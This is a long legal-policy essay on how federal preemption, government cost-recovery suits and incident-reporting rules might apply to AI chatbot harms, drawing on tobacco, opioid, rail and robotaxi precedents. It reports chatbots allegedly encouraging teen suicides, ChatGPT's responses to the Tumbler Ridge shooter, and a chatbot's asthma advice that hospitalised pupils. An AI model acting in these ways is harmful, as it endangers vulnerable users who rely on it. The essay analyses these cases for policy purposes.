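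People with weak legal claims can still get money if they settle before a court rules against claims like theirs. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) described a proposed $7.25 billion settlement of Roundup claims. A judge had given the settlement preliminary approval, and a hearing was set for 19 August. Monsanto had agreed to it before the Supreme Court ruled in *Durnell*, when the company still risked losing tens of thousands of cases. Claimants who come forward after a ruling like that have much less to bargain with.

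Congress has occasionally replaced lawsuits with other ways of compensating victims. Since 1988 a federal programme, funded by a small tax on each dose, has compensated people injured by childhood vaccines without requiring them to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. In return, the law bars most suits over vaccine design. No such fund exists for pesticides or generic drugs. When suits over those products fail, the victim, the victim's insurer and the state's public programmes share the cost.

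### Chatbot deaths, with no national standard in the way

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a character from *Game of Thrones* on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Fortune (2026) reported that the claims in her case and similar ones included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability.

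Much of Garcia's case was about design. According to her complaint, the company rated the app suitable for children 12 and over until mid-2024. Legal Newsline reported that the judge, Anne Conway, described how the characters imitated human habits, such as stuttering to show nerves. In May 2025 Conway refused to dismiss the suit on free-speech grounds because she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She also let the product claims continue where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

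No federal agency had approved Character.AI's design, so the company had nothing like Monsanto's defence. The same is true of OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge suits and in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents sued in August 2025 after he died by suicide. One order the Raines sought would require ChatGPT to end any conversation about methods of suicide. Under the working rule, state law clearly survives here because OpenAI could make that change without anyone's permission. The plaintiffs' harder tasks are proving that the chatbot caused the death and persuading judges that software is a product.

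Garcia's case never resolved these questions. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and with the families in four other cases. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. The judge then dismissed the suit. Conway's ruling can persuade other judges but does not bind them, and there was no trial, where the company's internal records would have come out. The settlement may have compensated one family without giving Florida the information it lacked.

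### Section 230: preemption without a standard

Section 230 bars state claims that treat a website as the publisher of other people's posts, so it displaces state law much as the pesticide statute does. But it put no agency in charge of what websites carry, whereas the pesticide statute put a federal agency in charge of the label.

Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot company depends on who provided the chatbot's words. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider. A company whose model composes a reply to an asthmatic child seems to be at least partly responsible for that reply. During argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a case about video recommendations, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content would not be protected. The Court did not decide the point.

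AI companies can answer that a model only rearranges what other people wrote, in response to a user's request. That argument is more convincing if the chatbot copied a wellness blog's advice about inhalers word for word and linked to it, much as a search engine would, than if it wrote the advice itself and adapted it to the child's age and symptoms. Character.AI has a somewhat better argument than OpenAI, because its users write the descriptions of many characters. But its lawyers relied on free speech, not Section 230, when they asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit.

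Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued after their sons died in a car crash at over 100 miles an hour while using a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. A federal appeals court let the case proceed because it concerned a feature Snap had built rather than anything users had posted. Plaintiffs in the 2026 social media trials made a similar argument, which could get them past both Section 230 and the free-speech defence (Education Week, 2026). The theory suits Garcia's complaint about stuttering characters better than it suits the asthma case, where the harm came from what the chatbot told the children.

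### How the wording of a federal AI law would decide these suits

Suppose Congress creates an agency that approves each chatbot's protocol for users who mention suicide. The agency approves a protocol in which the chatbot gives a crisis number and keeps talking. A teenager dies, and the parents sue in state court because the chatbot did not end the conversation.

| What Congress writes about state law | Closest cases | The parents' suit |
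|---|---|---|
| States may impose no requirement "in addition to or different from" the federal ones | *Riegel*, *Durnell* | Fails, unless the company departed from its approved protocol |
| The same, but obeying the federal standard does not exempt anyone from common-law liability | *Geier*, *Williamson* | Survives, unless the agency wanted conversations to continue or the company could not change the protocol alone |
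| Nothing | *Wyeth*, *Mensing* | Survives if the company could have tightened the protocol without permission |
| Common-law claims survive, and courts may not find that they obstruct the Act's purposes | *Silkwood* | Survives, unless the company could not obey both laws |
| States may not regulate AI, but generally applicable law stands | None | Probably survives, though the company will argue that a duty to end conversations applies only to chatbots |

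A federal law that preempts state "requirements" blocks many lawsuits, because courts read the word to include jury verdicts. A state attorney general commenting on the FRONTIER Act or any other federal bill should ask for a savings clause that names damages suits. The clause should also forbid courts to infer preemption from the law's general purposes, because the statute in Geier had a savings clause for damages suits and the plaintiff still lost.

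The type of federal regulation matters as much as the statute's clause on state law. Developers now change their models whenever they like, which puts them in Wyeth's position. If an agency had to approve every change, they would be closer to Monsanto's. The strictest federal system could therefore give companies the best protection from lawsuits. If a government asks for national licensing of AI, expecting more accountability, its residents could lose their right to sue.

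Justice Antonin Scalia gave a respectable argument for that bargain in *Riegel*, where he wrote that a jury sees the harm done by a dangerous design but not the patients who benefited from it, because they are not in court. Suppose that making chatbots end every conversation about suicide would save ten teenagers a year but lead to the deaths of fifteen others who had nobody else to talk to. The families of the ten could point to a transcript in which the chatbot kept talking, while the families of the fifteen would struggle to prove what a longer conversation would have done. An agency could count both groups, but a series of juries would probably push companies towards ending the conversations, even though more teenagers would die.

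The argument for deferring to a federal agency assumes that the agency has the facts. In *Bates*, the Court observed that lawsuits can prompt manufacturers to look for injuries and update their warnings. OpenAI and Character.AI know far more about their users' conversations than any regulator does, and an approval that rests on what a company chose to disclose deserves less deference. Congress could limit protection from suits to risks that companies had fully reported to the agency. It would have to write that condition into the statute, because in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) the Court held that injured patients cannot base a state-law claim on a company's deception of the FDA.

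## Recovering public money from the company: tobacco, opioids and OpenAI

Parents who win a lawsuit over a chatbot recover money for their family's loss. The government that paid for the ambulance, the police and the school counsellors usually gets back at most part of the medical bill. To recover the rest, it has to bring its own lawsuit, known as a cost recovery claim, for the public money it spent because of the harm the product caused. Courts in the United States and Canada have traditionally refused such claims unless a legislature had authorised them.

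In *United States v. Standard Oil* (1947), the federal government sued a company whose truck had hit a soldier, seeking less than 200 dollars for his hospital costs and army pay. The Supreme Court declined to recognize a right to repayment and left the matter to Congress, which created one in 1962. A federal appeals court ruled similarly in *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), where the city wanted the railway to pay for the emergency response after rail cars carrying gas derailed there. The court held that taxpayers bear the cost of public protection unless a statute provides otherwise.

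This rule makes some sense because the legislature has already chosen to provide police and hospitals to everyone and fund them through taxes, and the injured person already has their own claim. If every agency that responded to an accident could sue too, a moment's carelessness could bankrupt almost anyone.

Most governments do have a narrower right, called subrogation, to claim what a patient could have claimed. British Columbia's *Health Care Costs Recovery Act* (2008) goes somewhat further. It requires patients who sue to claim the public cost of their care as well, and it lets the province sue for that cost itself. But the province has to prove each patient's case. This was hopeless with smoking, because a province would have had to show why each of hundreds of thousands of people smoked, what made them ill and what each treatment cost.

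### British Columbia's tobacco law, step by step

British Columbia passed Canada's first tobacco cost-recovery law in 1997. A judge struck it down in February 2000 for reaching too far outside the province, and the legislature replaced it that year with the *Tobacco Damages and Health Care Costs Recovery Act*. The province sued the cigarette companies in January 2001, on the day the new act took effect.

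1. The province has a direct claim. It sues for its own health spending and does not depend on any smoker's right to sue, so the defence that a particular smoker knew the risks loses most of its force.
2. The province may prove its case for a whole population. It need not identify any patient, prove what caused any one person's illness or show what that person's treatment cost. Statistical studies count as evidence.
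3. The court presumes causation once the province has proved three things: that a company broke a duty it owed to people in British Columbia, such as the duty to warn them; that smoking can cause the disease; and that the company's type of product was on sale in the province during the breach. The court must then presume that people would not have smoked but for the breach, and that smoking made some of them ill.
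4. Each company owes a share of the total cost equal to its share of the market, unless it proves that its breach caused less of the smoking or less of the disease.

Suppose the province spent C$10 billion on the relevant diseases during the years of the breach, and one company sold 30 percent of the cigarettes. The company owes C$3 billion. If it proves that 40 percent of its customers would have smoked even after an honest warning, the amount falls to C$1.8 billion. Under ordinary law, the province would have had to prove why people smoked, and might have recovered nothing.

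Even with the presumption, the province must prove that the company breached a duty, not just that it sold a dangerous product. A company that had warned its customers properly would owe nothing.

### Why the courts upheld it

The tobacco companies argued that the act regulated conduct outside British Columbia, took away judges' independence and violated the rule of law by applying to the past and targeting one industry. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously rejected all three arguments in *British Columbia v. Imperial Tobacco* (2005). The act was about repaying the provincial government for the care of people in British Columbia, which fell under the province's power over property and civil rights. It did not matter that executives had made many of the decisions elsewhere. Judges still weighed the evidence and decided who was liable, although the legislature had changed the burden of proof.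 The Canadian constitution does not generally forbid retroactive civil laws or laws that single out an industry.

*Sanis Health v. British Columbia* (2024) concerned the province's 2018 opioid law, which copied most of the tobacco method and added a provision that lets British Columbia bring a class action on behalf of the other Canadian governments, including the federal government, unless they opt out. Several drug companies objected that one province was legislating about the rights of others. The Supreme Court upheld the provision, with Justice Suzanne Côté dissenting. The majority held that it was only procedural, since each government's rights still depended on its own law and any of them could opt out.

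An opioid-style class action helps small provinces because one government does most of the work. A province with four lawyers on the subject gets roughly the same access to the evidence as Ontario. In the earlier tobacco litigation, six provinces pooled their work by hiring one group of lawyers for a share of the winnings, as the B.C. government announced, but each still had to run its own case.

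### What the money came to, and how long it took

| Dispute | Start | Outcome | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, tobacco | Statute in 1994 | Settlement in 1997 | $11.3 billion over 25 years |
| 46 US states, tobacco | First state lawsuit, by Mississippi, in 1994 | Settlement in November 1998 | About $206 billion over 25 years |
| Canadian provinces and territories, tobacco | British Columbia's statute in 1997 | A judge approved the plan in March 2025 | About C$24.7 billion, part of a C$32.5 billion total |
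| US states and cities, opioids | Mississippi's lawsuit in 2015 | Main settlements from 2021 onwards | More than $50 billion, over up to 18 years |
| Canadian governments, opioids | British Columbia's statute in 2018 | Purdue Canada settled in 2022; the rest of the case continues | C$150 million so far from Purdue |

The Canadian tobacco companies made their first payments under the plan in the summer of 2025, 28 years after the first statute. At 3 percent interest, a dollar that arrives 28 years late is worth 44 cents. The provinces had claimed more than C$500 billion and settled for about 5 percent of it.

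After the constitutional challenge, which took years, the companies argued that Canada's federal government should share the cost because its officials had encouraged smokers to switch to "light" cigarettes. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2011 because courts do not hold governments liable in negligence for core policy decisions. In 2019, after losing a large case brought by Quebec smokers, all three companies obtained protection from their creditors, and six more years of negotiation followed.

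Florida got its money much sooner. Its 1994 statute, like British Columbia's, allowed statistical proof and market-share liability, and the tobacco companies settled three years later. They faced nearly every state at once, a trial date was approaching, and they feared how a jury would react to their own documents. The American opioid cases mostly relied on public nuisance and consumer law rather than a special statute, which was riskier. Oklahoma won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson at trial in 2019, but the state's supreme court overturned the entire award in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of medicines.

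American states put little of their money from the tobacco companies into tobacco control. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the 46 states receiving payments from 2000 to 2005 allocated 30 percent to health care, 23 percent to budget shortfalls and 3.5 percent to tobacco control. The 23 percent is easier to defend than the 3.5 percent. A state that has already paid the hospital bills can reasonably spend a refund on other things, but the companies were still selling cigarettes and new smokers still needed hospital care.

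The main opioid settlement, with Johnson & Johnson and three distributors, requires states to spend at least 85 percent of the money on treating and preventing addiction. Enforcement is weaker than this wording suggests. KFF Health News reporters and researchers traced roughly the first $6 billion and found no public record of how about a third was used. The Canadian tobacco plan sets aside about C$1 billion for a foundation on tobacco-related disease but lets the provinces spend their own share as they like, which the Canadian Cancer Society opposed.

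### The 2024 bill

In March 2024 British Columbia proposed a bill that would have extended the tobacco method to harmful products in general. The attorney general, Niki Sharma, modelled it on the province's tobacco and opioid laws, according to SaskNow's *B.C. law to recover health costs from 'wrongdoers' behind harmful products*. The government listed hospital treatment, doctors' appointments and preventive measures among the costs it could claim, and directors and officers would have been personally liable. In its announcement, it named social media companies whose algorithms harm children and makers of products designed to create addiction.

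Business groups objected that the wording could apply to almost any company that sold something risky. On 23 April the government put the bill on hold after Meta, TikTok, Snap and X agreed to discuss online safety with it, and the bill lapsed when the legislature dissolved for the October election. The companies agreed to talk within six weeks of the bill's introduction, which suggests that the threat gave the province some leverage, though some people would call giving up the proposed power in return for talks a poor bargain.

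The bill would have only partly helped the province after Tumbler Ridge. The province could have used it to claim for hospital care, perhaps with a presumption of causation. But the province's largest single expense is a new school, which does not appear to be a health cost.

### The claim against OpenAI

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 21 September 2026 over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. The province is seeking the cost of the replacement school, mental health care and other effects of the attack, as well as a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026, drawing on the Guardian). It has promised to spend any proceeds on the town.

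Ministers compare British Columbia's case against OpenAI to the tobacco and opioid cases, but its legal basis is different. According to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the complaint alleges negligence and an unsafe product. Those are ordinary claims, with no presumption of causation and no liability based on market share. In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* (2026), the lawyer Kyla Lee partly explains why the province is claiming public costs. Provincial law sharply limits what a family can recover for the death of a child, so suing in the families' place would bring the province little.

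The first obstacle is the old rule against such claims. The federal appeals court that covers California decided *Flagstaff*, although under Arizona law, and a California state court reached a similar result in 1986 over the cost of policing protests at a nuclear plant. In 2001 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., also rejected claims by Guatemala, Nicaragua and Ukraine for the cost of treating their smokers, because the governments' losses were too indirect.

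There are ways round this. Federal judges in San Francisco have let school districts sue over what they spent dealing with pupils' vaping and social media use. A school board also has a more conventional claim than a province, since it has lost the use of its own building. *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting* (Omid, 2026) reports that the province is working with the Peace River South board on the case. If the judge applied British Columbia law, the province could also rely on its 2008 act to claim the hospital bills. The act would not cover the school, though, and Ottawa is paying for half of the construction anyway.

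### Did OpenAI have a duty to warn?

People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's violence. The California Supreme Court made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), after a student told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman and then killed her. The court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient creates a duty to take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

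OpenAI asked the court on 7 December to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing that it has no such "special duty to warn", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). A chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users, did not agree to treat any of them, and may not know whether a message describes a real plan or a fictional one. The therapist in *Tarasoff* could also identify the victim, whereas nothing OpenAI has acknowledged shows that it knew whom this user might attack.

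The province has two answers. The first is that OpenAI's own reviewers singled this user out, so the company had already done the hard part and only had to make a telephone call. The second is that Canadian law may be slightly more receptive to the province's claim than California's. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a party did not have to stop a drunk guest from driving, but it recognised that businesses which profit from a risky activity can owe duties to the public. Lee notes that no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company owes such a duty.

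The other answer is that OpenAI was more than a bystander. If ChatGPT's replies made the attack more likely, the company helped to create the danger, and the rule about strangers no longer protects it. The design claim therefore matters more to the province than Sharma's emphasis on the failure to notify police suggests. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, called ChatGPT's responses "a central issue" and noted that the user had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. ChatGPT could still have given her some very bad answers at other times.

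### California or British Columbia

OpenAI wants the dispute moved to British Columbia. It told the court that the province's interest in the tragedy "far outweighs" California's interest in regulating local companies (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Much of the evidence about causation is also in the province, where a California court cannot summon witnesses, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). Sharma answers that OpenAI decided not to call the police while in the United States.

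OpenAI has a strong precedent in *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), in which the US Supreme Court sent a suit over a plane crash in Scotland to the Scottish courts, although the plane and its propeller were made in the US. The Court gave less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court than to an American plaintiff's. Corley had not ruled on the question by early December.

OpenAI has been less willing to accept Canadian courts in other disputes. It resisted a copyright suit by news publishers in Ontario until November, when the province's top court dismissed its appeal, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). It is also fighting the British Columbia privacy commissioner's demand for documents. A judge who sends the Tumbler Ridge cases to Canada could make OpenAI promise to accept the provincial court's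 authority and hand over its American records.

| | Suit in California | Suit in British Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff and records | Within the court's reach | Obtainable with an American court's help |
| Police, clinic and school witnesses | Mostly have to volunteer, or testify at a Canadian court's request | Within the court's reach |
| Collecting damages | Direct | The province must ask a Californian court to recognise the judgment |
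| An order to change ChatGPT | Enforceable where OpenAI works | California's statute on foreign judgments covers only money |

Moving the case would carry a risk for OpenAI too. Under *Imperial Tobacco*, British Columbia's legislature could pass a retroactive law that lets the province claim the cost of a school from an AI company and puts the burden of proof on the company. A provincial court would have to apply it. California would be less certain to enforce the judgment, because OpenAI would argue that the law is a penalty aimed at a single company, and California does not enforce foreign penalties.

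### Why the tobacco method does not fit a single shooting

The tobacco laws work because uncertainty about individual cases mostly averages out across a large group. If smokers get lung cancer at 20 times the rate of non-smokers, smoking causes (20 − 1)/20, or 95 percent, of their cases. Among 1,000 smokers with lung cancer, about 950 got it from smoking. Nobody can identify which 950, but the province doesn't need to know that to estimate how much smoking added to its health spending.

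A single shooting has no such rate. A call in June 2025 would either have stopped this attack or not, depending on the particular facts. With an expert's estimate of how often warnings avert planned school attacks, the province would recover everything if the estimate was above half and nothing if it was not. Neither result would measure the loss OpenAI's silence caused.

A presumption of causation would also be harder to justify than it was for tobacco. The cigarette companies knew more than anyone about why people bought their products. In OpenAI's case, the decisive records belong to the police, the clinics and the school, most of which answer to the province that would benefit from the presumption. To rebut the presumption, OpenAI would have to use its opponent's documents to prove that the province's own services would have failed.

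Dividing the blame by market share would not help either. OpenAI says the shooter disliked ChatGPT's updates in the autumn of 2025, wrote that she would switch to another company's model, and then cut her ChatGPT use by more than 90 percent. If she did switch, dividing the blame would depend on the other model's responses to her, which sales figures cannot show.

Settlement may therefore matter more than any ruling, as it did for tobacco. Premier David Eby accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI has less reason to bargain than the cigarette makers had, because it faces one province with an untested claim for the low hundreds of millions at most. But it also faces bad publicity and dozens of bereaved and injured plaintiffs in the same court.

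The method would fit an AI harm that resembled smoking, with many users, a common injury and a measurable rate. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges something close to this, that OpenAI addicted minors across the state, although it relies on consumer law and nuisance. Suppose 100,000 teenagers in a province use a chatbot heavily, and 1.5 percent of them need hospital care for a mental illness each year, against 1 percent of similar teenagers who don't use it. The province could claim C$10 million a year for the 500 extra admissions, at C$20,000 each.

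The weak point is the word "similar". Unhappiness may lead teenagers to talk to chatbots more, in which case some of the 500 would have gone to hospital anyway. Researchers dealt with the same objection about smoking by following tens of thousands of people for decades, and had finished most of that work long before British Columbia sued. A study that could support a claim about chatbots would need both the company's usage logs and the province's hospital records.

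## Getting incident reports and a share in enforcement: rail disasters and self-driving cars

A province that wants a chatbot company's usage logs usually has to sue for them after people have been harmed. A national law could instead make companies report failures to the governments that deal with the consequences. The national government can grant this without giving up any power over the technology, so it is one of the easier concessions for those governments to win. Canadian towns won a version of it from the railways in 2013, after a train destroyed the centre of one town.

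### Lac-Mégantic

Canada's federal government regulates railways that cross provincial or national borders. On the night of 5 July 2013, an engineer for the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA) parked 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, a Quebec town of about 6,000 people, and went to a hotel. A locomotive caught fire. Firefighters from the nearby village of Nantes put out the flames, shut down the engine, and left after a railway employee at the scene talked to the company's control centre. The engine had been keeping the air brakes pressurized, and the engineer had set too few handbrakes to hold the train. Around 1 a.m. it rolled into the town centre, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people.

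Local people could see oil trains passing through, but no rule entitled the town or the province to know how much oil they carried, how dangerous it was or where crews left the trains overnight. The traffic was also new, having grown from about 500 carloads of crude on Canadian railways in 2009 to 160,000 in 2013.

MMA did not pay the clean-up crews it had hired, and by the end of July the town said it had covered C$7.8 million of their costs. The railway had C$25 million of liability insurance and sought protection from its creditors in August. Quebec promised C$60 million in emergency aid within a week of the derailment. Ottawa matched it and later offered up to C$95 million to cover half the cost of decontamination. About 25 companies eventually paid some C$450 million into a fund for victims and governments. Quebec also sued Canadian Pacific, which had hauled the oil for part of its journey,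 and at first put its losses at C$409 million. A judge rejected the suit in December 2022.

Ottawa changed its own safety rules within three weeks. In July, Transport Canada (2013) announced an emergency directive banning one-person crews on trains carrying dangerous goods in tank cars. Municipalities did not gain a right to information until 20 November, when Transport Canada's *Protective Direction No. 32* (2013) required every railway to give each municipality on its lines yearly totals of the dangerous goods it carried there. The Railway Association of Canada (2013) welcomed the order and said that railways had always shared such information.

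The order left out a good deal.

- **Timing.** Firefighting in Canada's *Railways must provide info on transport of dangerous goods* (2013) pointed out that the figures would arrive months or even a year after the goods had passed. Smaller railways such as MMA also had to report a significant change promptly, but the largest ones did not.
- **Degree of danger.** Railways had to give each substance's name, class and identification number. Investigators found that the papers for the Lac-Mégantic oil had put it in too mild a hazard group, and the order did not ask for that group at all.
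- **Operations and failures.** A town would not learn that a railway left trains unattended uphill, or that a train had rolled away elsewhere.
- **Recipients.** Only an emergency planner on a federal list received the figures, after promising to keep them confidential. Provinces were not on the list of recipients.
- **Follow-up.** A town that disliked what it read gained no power to question the railway or object.

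Confidentiality has a purpose, because a saboteur could use a timetable of explosive cargo. But yearly totals would be of little use to an attacker, and the secrecy meant that a mayor could not tell residents what was passing their houses.

Ottawa fixed part of this in 2016. According to Transport Canada's *Overview of Protective Direction No. 36*, the largest railways must now report their dangerous goods traffic within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so a town hears about a January train by the end of April. They must also warn a town before running a full train of any class of dangerous goods that no full train has carried through it in the past year. They publish the top ten dangerous goods for each province, and planners may share the detailed figures with neighbouring municipalities under a joint emergency agreement. Alberta's rural municipalities welcomed the permission to share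 in AAMDC's *Government of Canada Announces New Rail Safety Measure* (2016). The new order still covers only cargo, so a town can use it to plan for a fire but not to find out whether a railway has become careless.

### San Francisco's robotaxis

San Francisco had a similar problem with its own state. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless taxis may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Cities have no say over where the cars go and cannot fine the companies, as Government Technology explained.

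In August 2023 the commission was about to decide whether Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, could sell rides across all of San Francisco at all hours. It asked how often their cars had stopped unexpectedly. City officials led by the fire chief replied in a presentation, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023): "SF doesn't know. Operators don't disclose this information." The city's transit officials had already spent years trying to get data on Uber and Lyft from the companies and the state, according to The Frisc.

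So the city had made its own record. Firefighters had written 55 reports of driverless cars that blocked fire stations, drove into emergency scenes, or hit or nearly hit crews and equipment. They used a form called "Unusual Occurrence" until June, when the department renamed it "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", according to Mission Local (2023). Residents and city workers had also reported almost 600 incidents of all kinds in about a year, which the city thought was a fraction of the true number.

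The companies' figures were narrower. Waymo told the commission that it had sent staff to retrieve a stopped car 58 times, and that this had taken ten minutes on average. The count left out cars it had moved remotely. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said that a fire can double in size in one minute.

The commission approved both companies on 10 August, by three votes to one, with no limit on hours, area or fleet size. The City and County of San Francisco complained in *San Francisco’s Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (2023) that Waymo did not have to track its interference with emergency crews, let alone report it. There was a respectable case for approval. Waymo has data showing that its cars cause far fewer serious injuries than human drivers, and Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, discusses these data alongside the trouble the cars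 cause emergency services. If the data are right, keeping the cars off the road would also have led to deaths. But that does not justify letting the companies keep their failures private.

### What Cruise told its regulators

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman at a San Francisco crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

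| Regulator | What Cruise first told it | When it received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (federal) | A spoken summary and a written report, neither of which mentioned the dragging | 3 October, but Cruise never corrected the report |
| DMV (state) | A video that ended when the car first stopped, according to the DMV | 13 October |
| Utilities commission (state) | A telephone account without the dragging | 19 October |

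Cruise disputed the DMV's version, and its spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the company had shown the DMV the complete video several times on 3 October. The California Highway Patrol, which was at the meeting, backed the DMV. Federal prosecutors did accept one point in Cruise's favor, that technical trouble had stopped part of the video from playing for the federal agency.

The omission came to light partly because several agencies were asking about the incident. A single regulator with only one summary could easily have closed the case. The California DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency, according to its *Order of Suspension* (2023). The utilities commission then learned from the DMV that a longer video might exist.

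The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, three weeks after the collision, which took its driverless cars off California's roads. The financial penalties were small by comparison. The commission collected the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had waited for the facts (Claims Journal, 2024). In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a federal charge of filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

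The commission's case rested on a rule that legislators could copy in AI laws. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023) explains that a company can break the commission's honesty rule by leaving out essential facts, and investigators do not have to prove that it meant to mislead.

### What California changed, and what it kept

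State senator Dave Cortese's SB 915 would have let cities of 250,000 or more people make their own robotaxi rules, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 915 (Cortese)* (2024). It passed the Senate 26 to 9, but Cortese withdrew it from the Assembly that summer.

Cities got narrower powers through another law and the DMV's new regulations. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists them:

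- Local emergency officials can close an area electronically, and a company must order its cars out within two minutes.
- Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds.
- Police can send a company a "notice of AV noncompliance" when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.
- Companies must report system failures, stranded cars and hard braking to the DMV.

The police notices began on 1 July 2026. A notice records a violation but carries no fine, so the DMV decides whether to act on it. The city still has no right of its own to the companies' failure data, which go to the state.

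Three days later, stalled Waymo cars worsened the gridlock at San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the state to set standards for major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). A city supervisor proposed fines for blocking emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). Companies also did not have to send anyone to the scene of an obstruction, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026), which Conklin wrote on behalf of the state's cities. Cortese's new bill, SB 1246, would set statewide standards for remote operators and local technicians, and the legislature has sent it to the governor.

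The DMV moved faster in November. Three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another seemed to try to get past a Highway Patrol traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). It had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, which made further leniency harder to justify. State officers were also among the witnesses, which may have helped. The city's firefighters had filed 55 reports in 2023 without getting any restriction. A week after the freeway ban, Murga (2026) reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that San Diego's transport officials were still asking for more local control.

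### Who hears about an AI failure

AI laws also differ in whom a company has to tell about an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the American reporting deadlines, including those in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill that two members of Congress published in June 2026.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Does the government where the harm occurred hear? |
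|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent danger | The state's emergency services office; in urgent cases, whichever authority fits the incident | In California, yes. Elsewhere, only if the company judges it the right authority in an urgent case |
| New York (from January 2027) and Illinois | 72 hours | The state | Only in that state |
| Draft Great American AI Act | 15 days or 24 hours | A federal centre for AI standards | Not directly |
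| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The responsible authority in the member state where the incident occurred | Yes, at national level |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Without undue delay | The Commission's AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | Not necessarily |
| Canada, Bill C-34 | None | Guidelines on when to notify the federal police | No duty to tell a province |

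Only the EU's high-risk rule sends incident reports to authorities based on where the harm occurred. Even under that rule, a German Land receives reports directly only if it runs the responsible authority. A report about grading software that wrongs public school pupils should go to the Land's own supervisor, while one about hiring software that wrongs job applicants goes to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator. Most incidents involving AI in medical devices fall under separate device law, and in Germany those reports go to a federal institute. The reporting duty will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

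Which events must be reported matters as much as who receives the reports. None of the American laws would have required a report about the three pupils who ended up in hospital because of a chatbot's advice on asthma, since those laws deal with catastrophic risk. In the EU, the developer might have had to tell the AI Office if its model was among the most powerful and the developer knew about the hospital stays, but the Office would have had no duty to contact the school.

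British Columbia can still press for changes to Bill C-34. Gowling WLG noted that many of the bill's requirements remain undefined. Its guidelines would send the most urgent warnings to the RCMP, which suits British Columbia. But Ontario and Quebec have their own provincial police, so a warning there could reach a force that does not patrol the place in danger. An amendment could require companies to also alert the local police and a provincial office.

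### Concurrent enforcement

A government that learns of a violation also needs someone willing to act on it. Under concurrent enforcement, the national legislature writes one rule and lets both federal and state governments enforce it. Companies face a single standard, and a state does not have to wait for a federal agency with other priorities.

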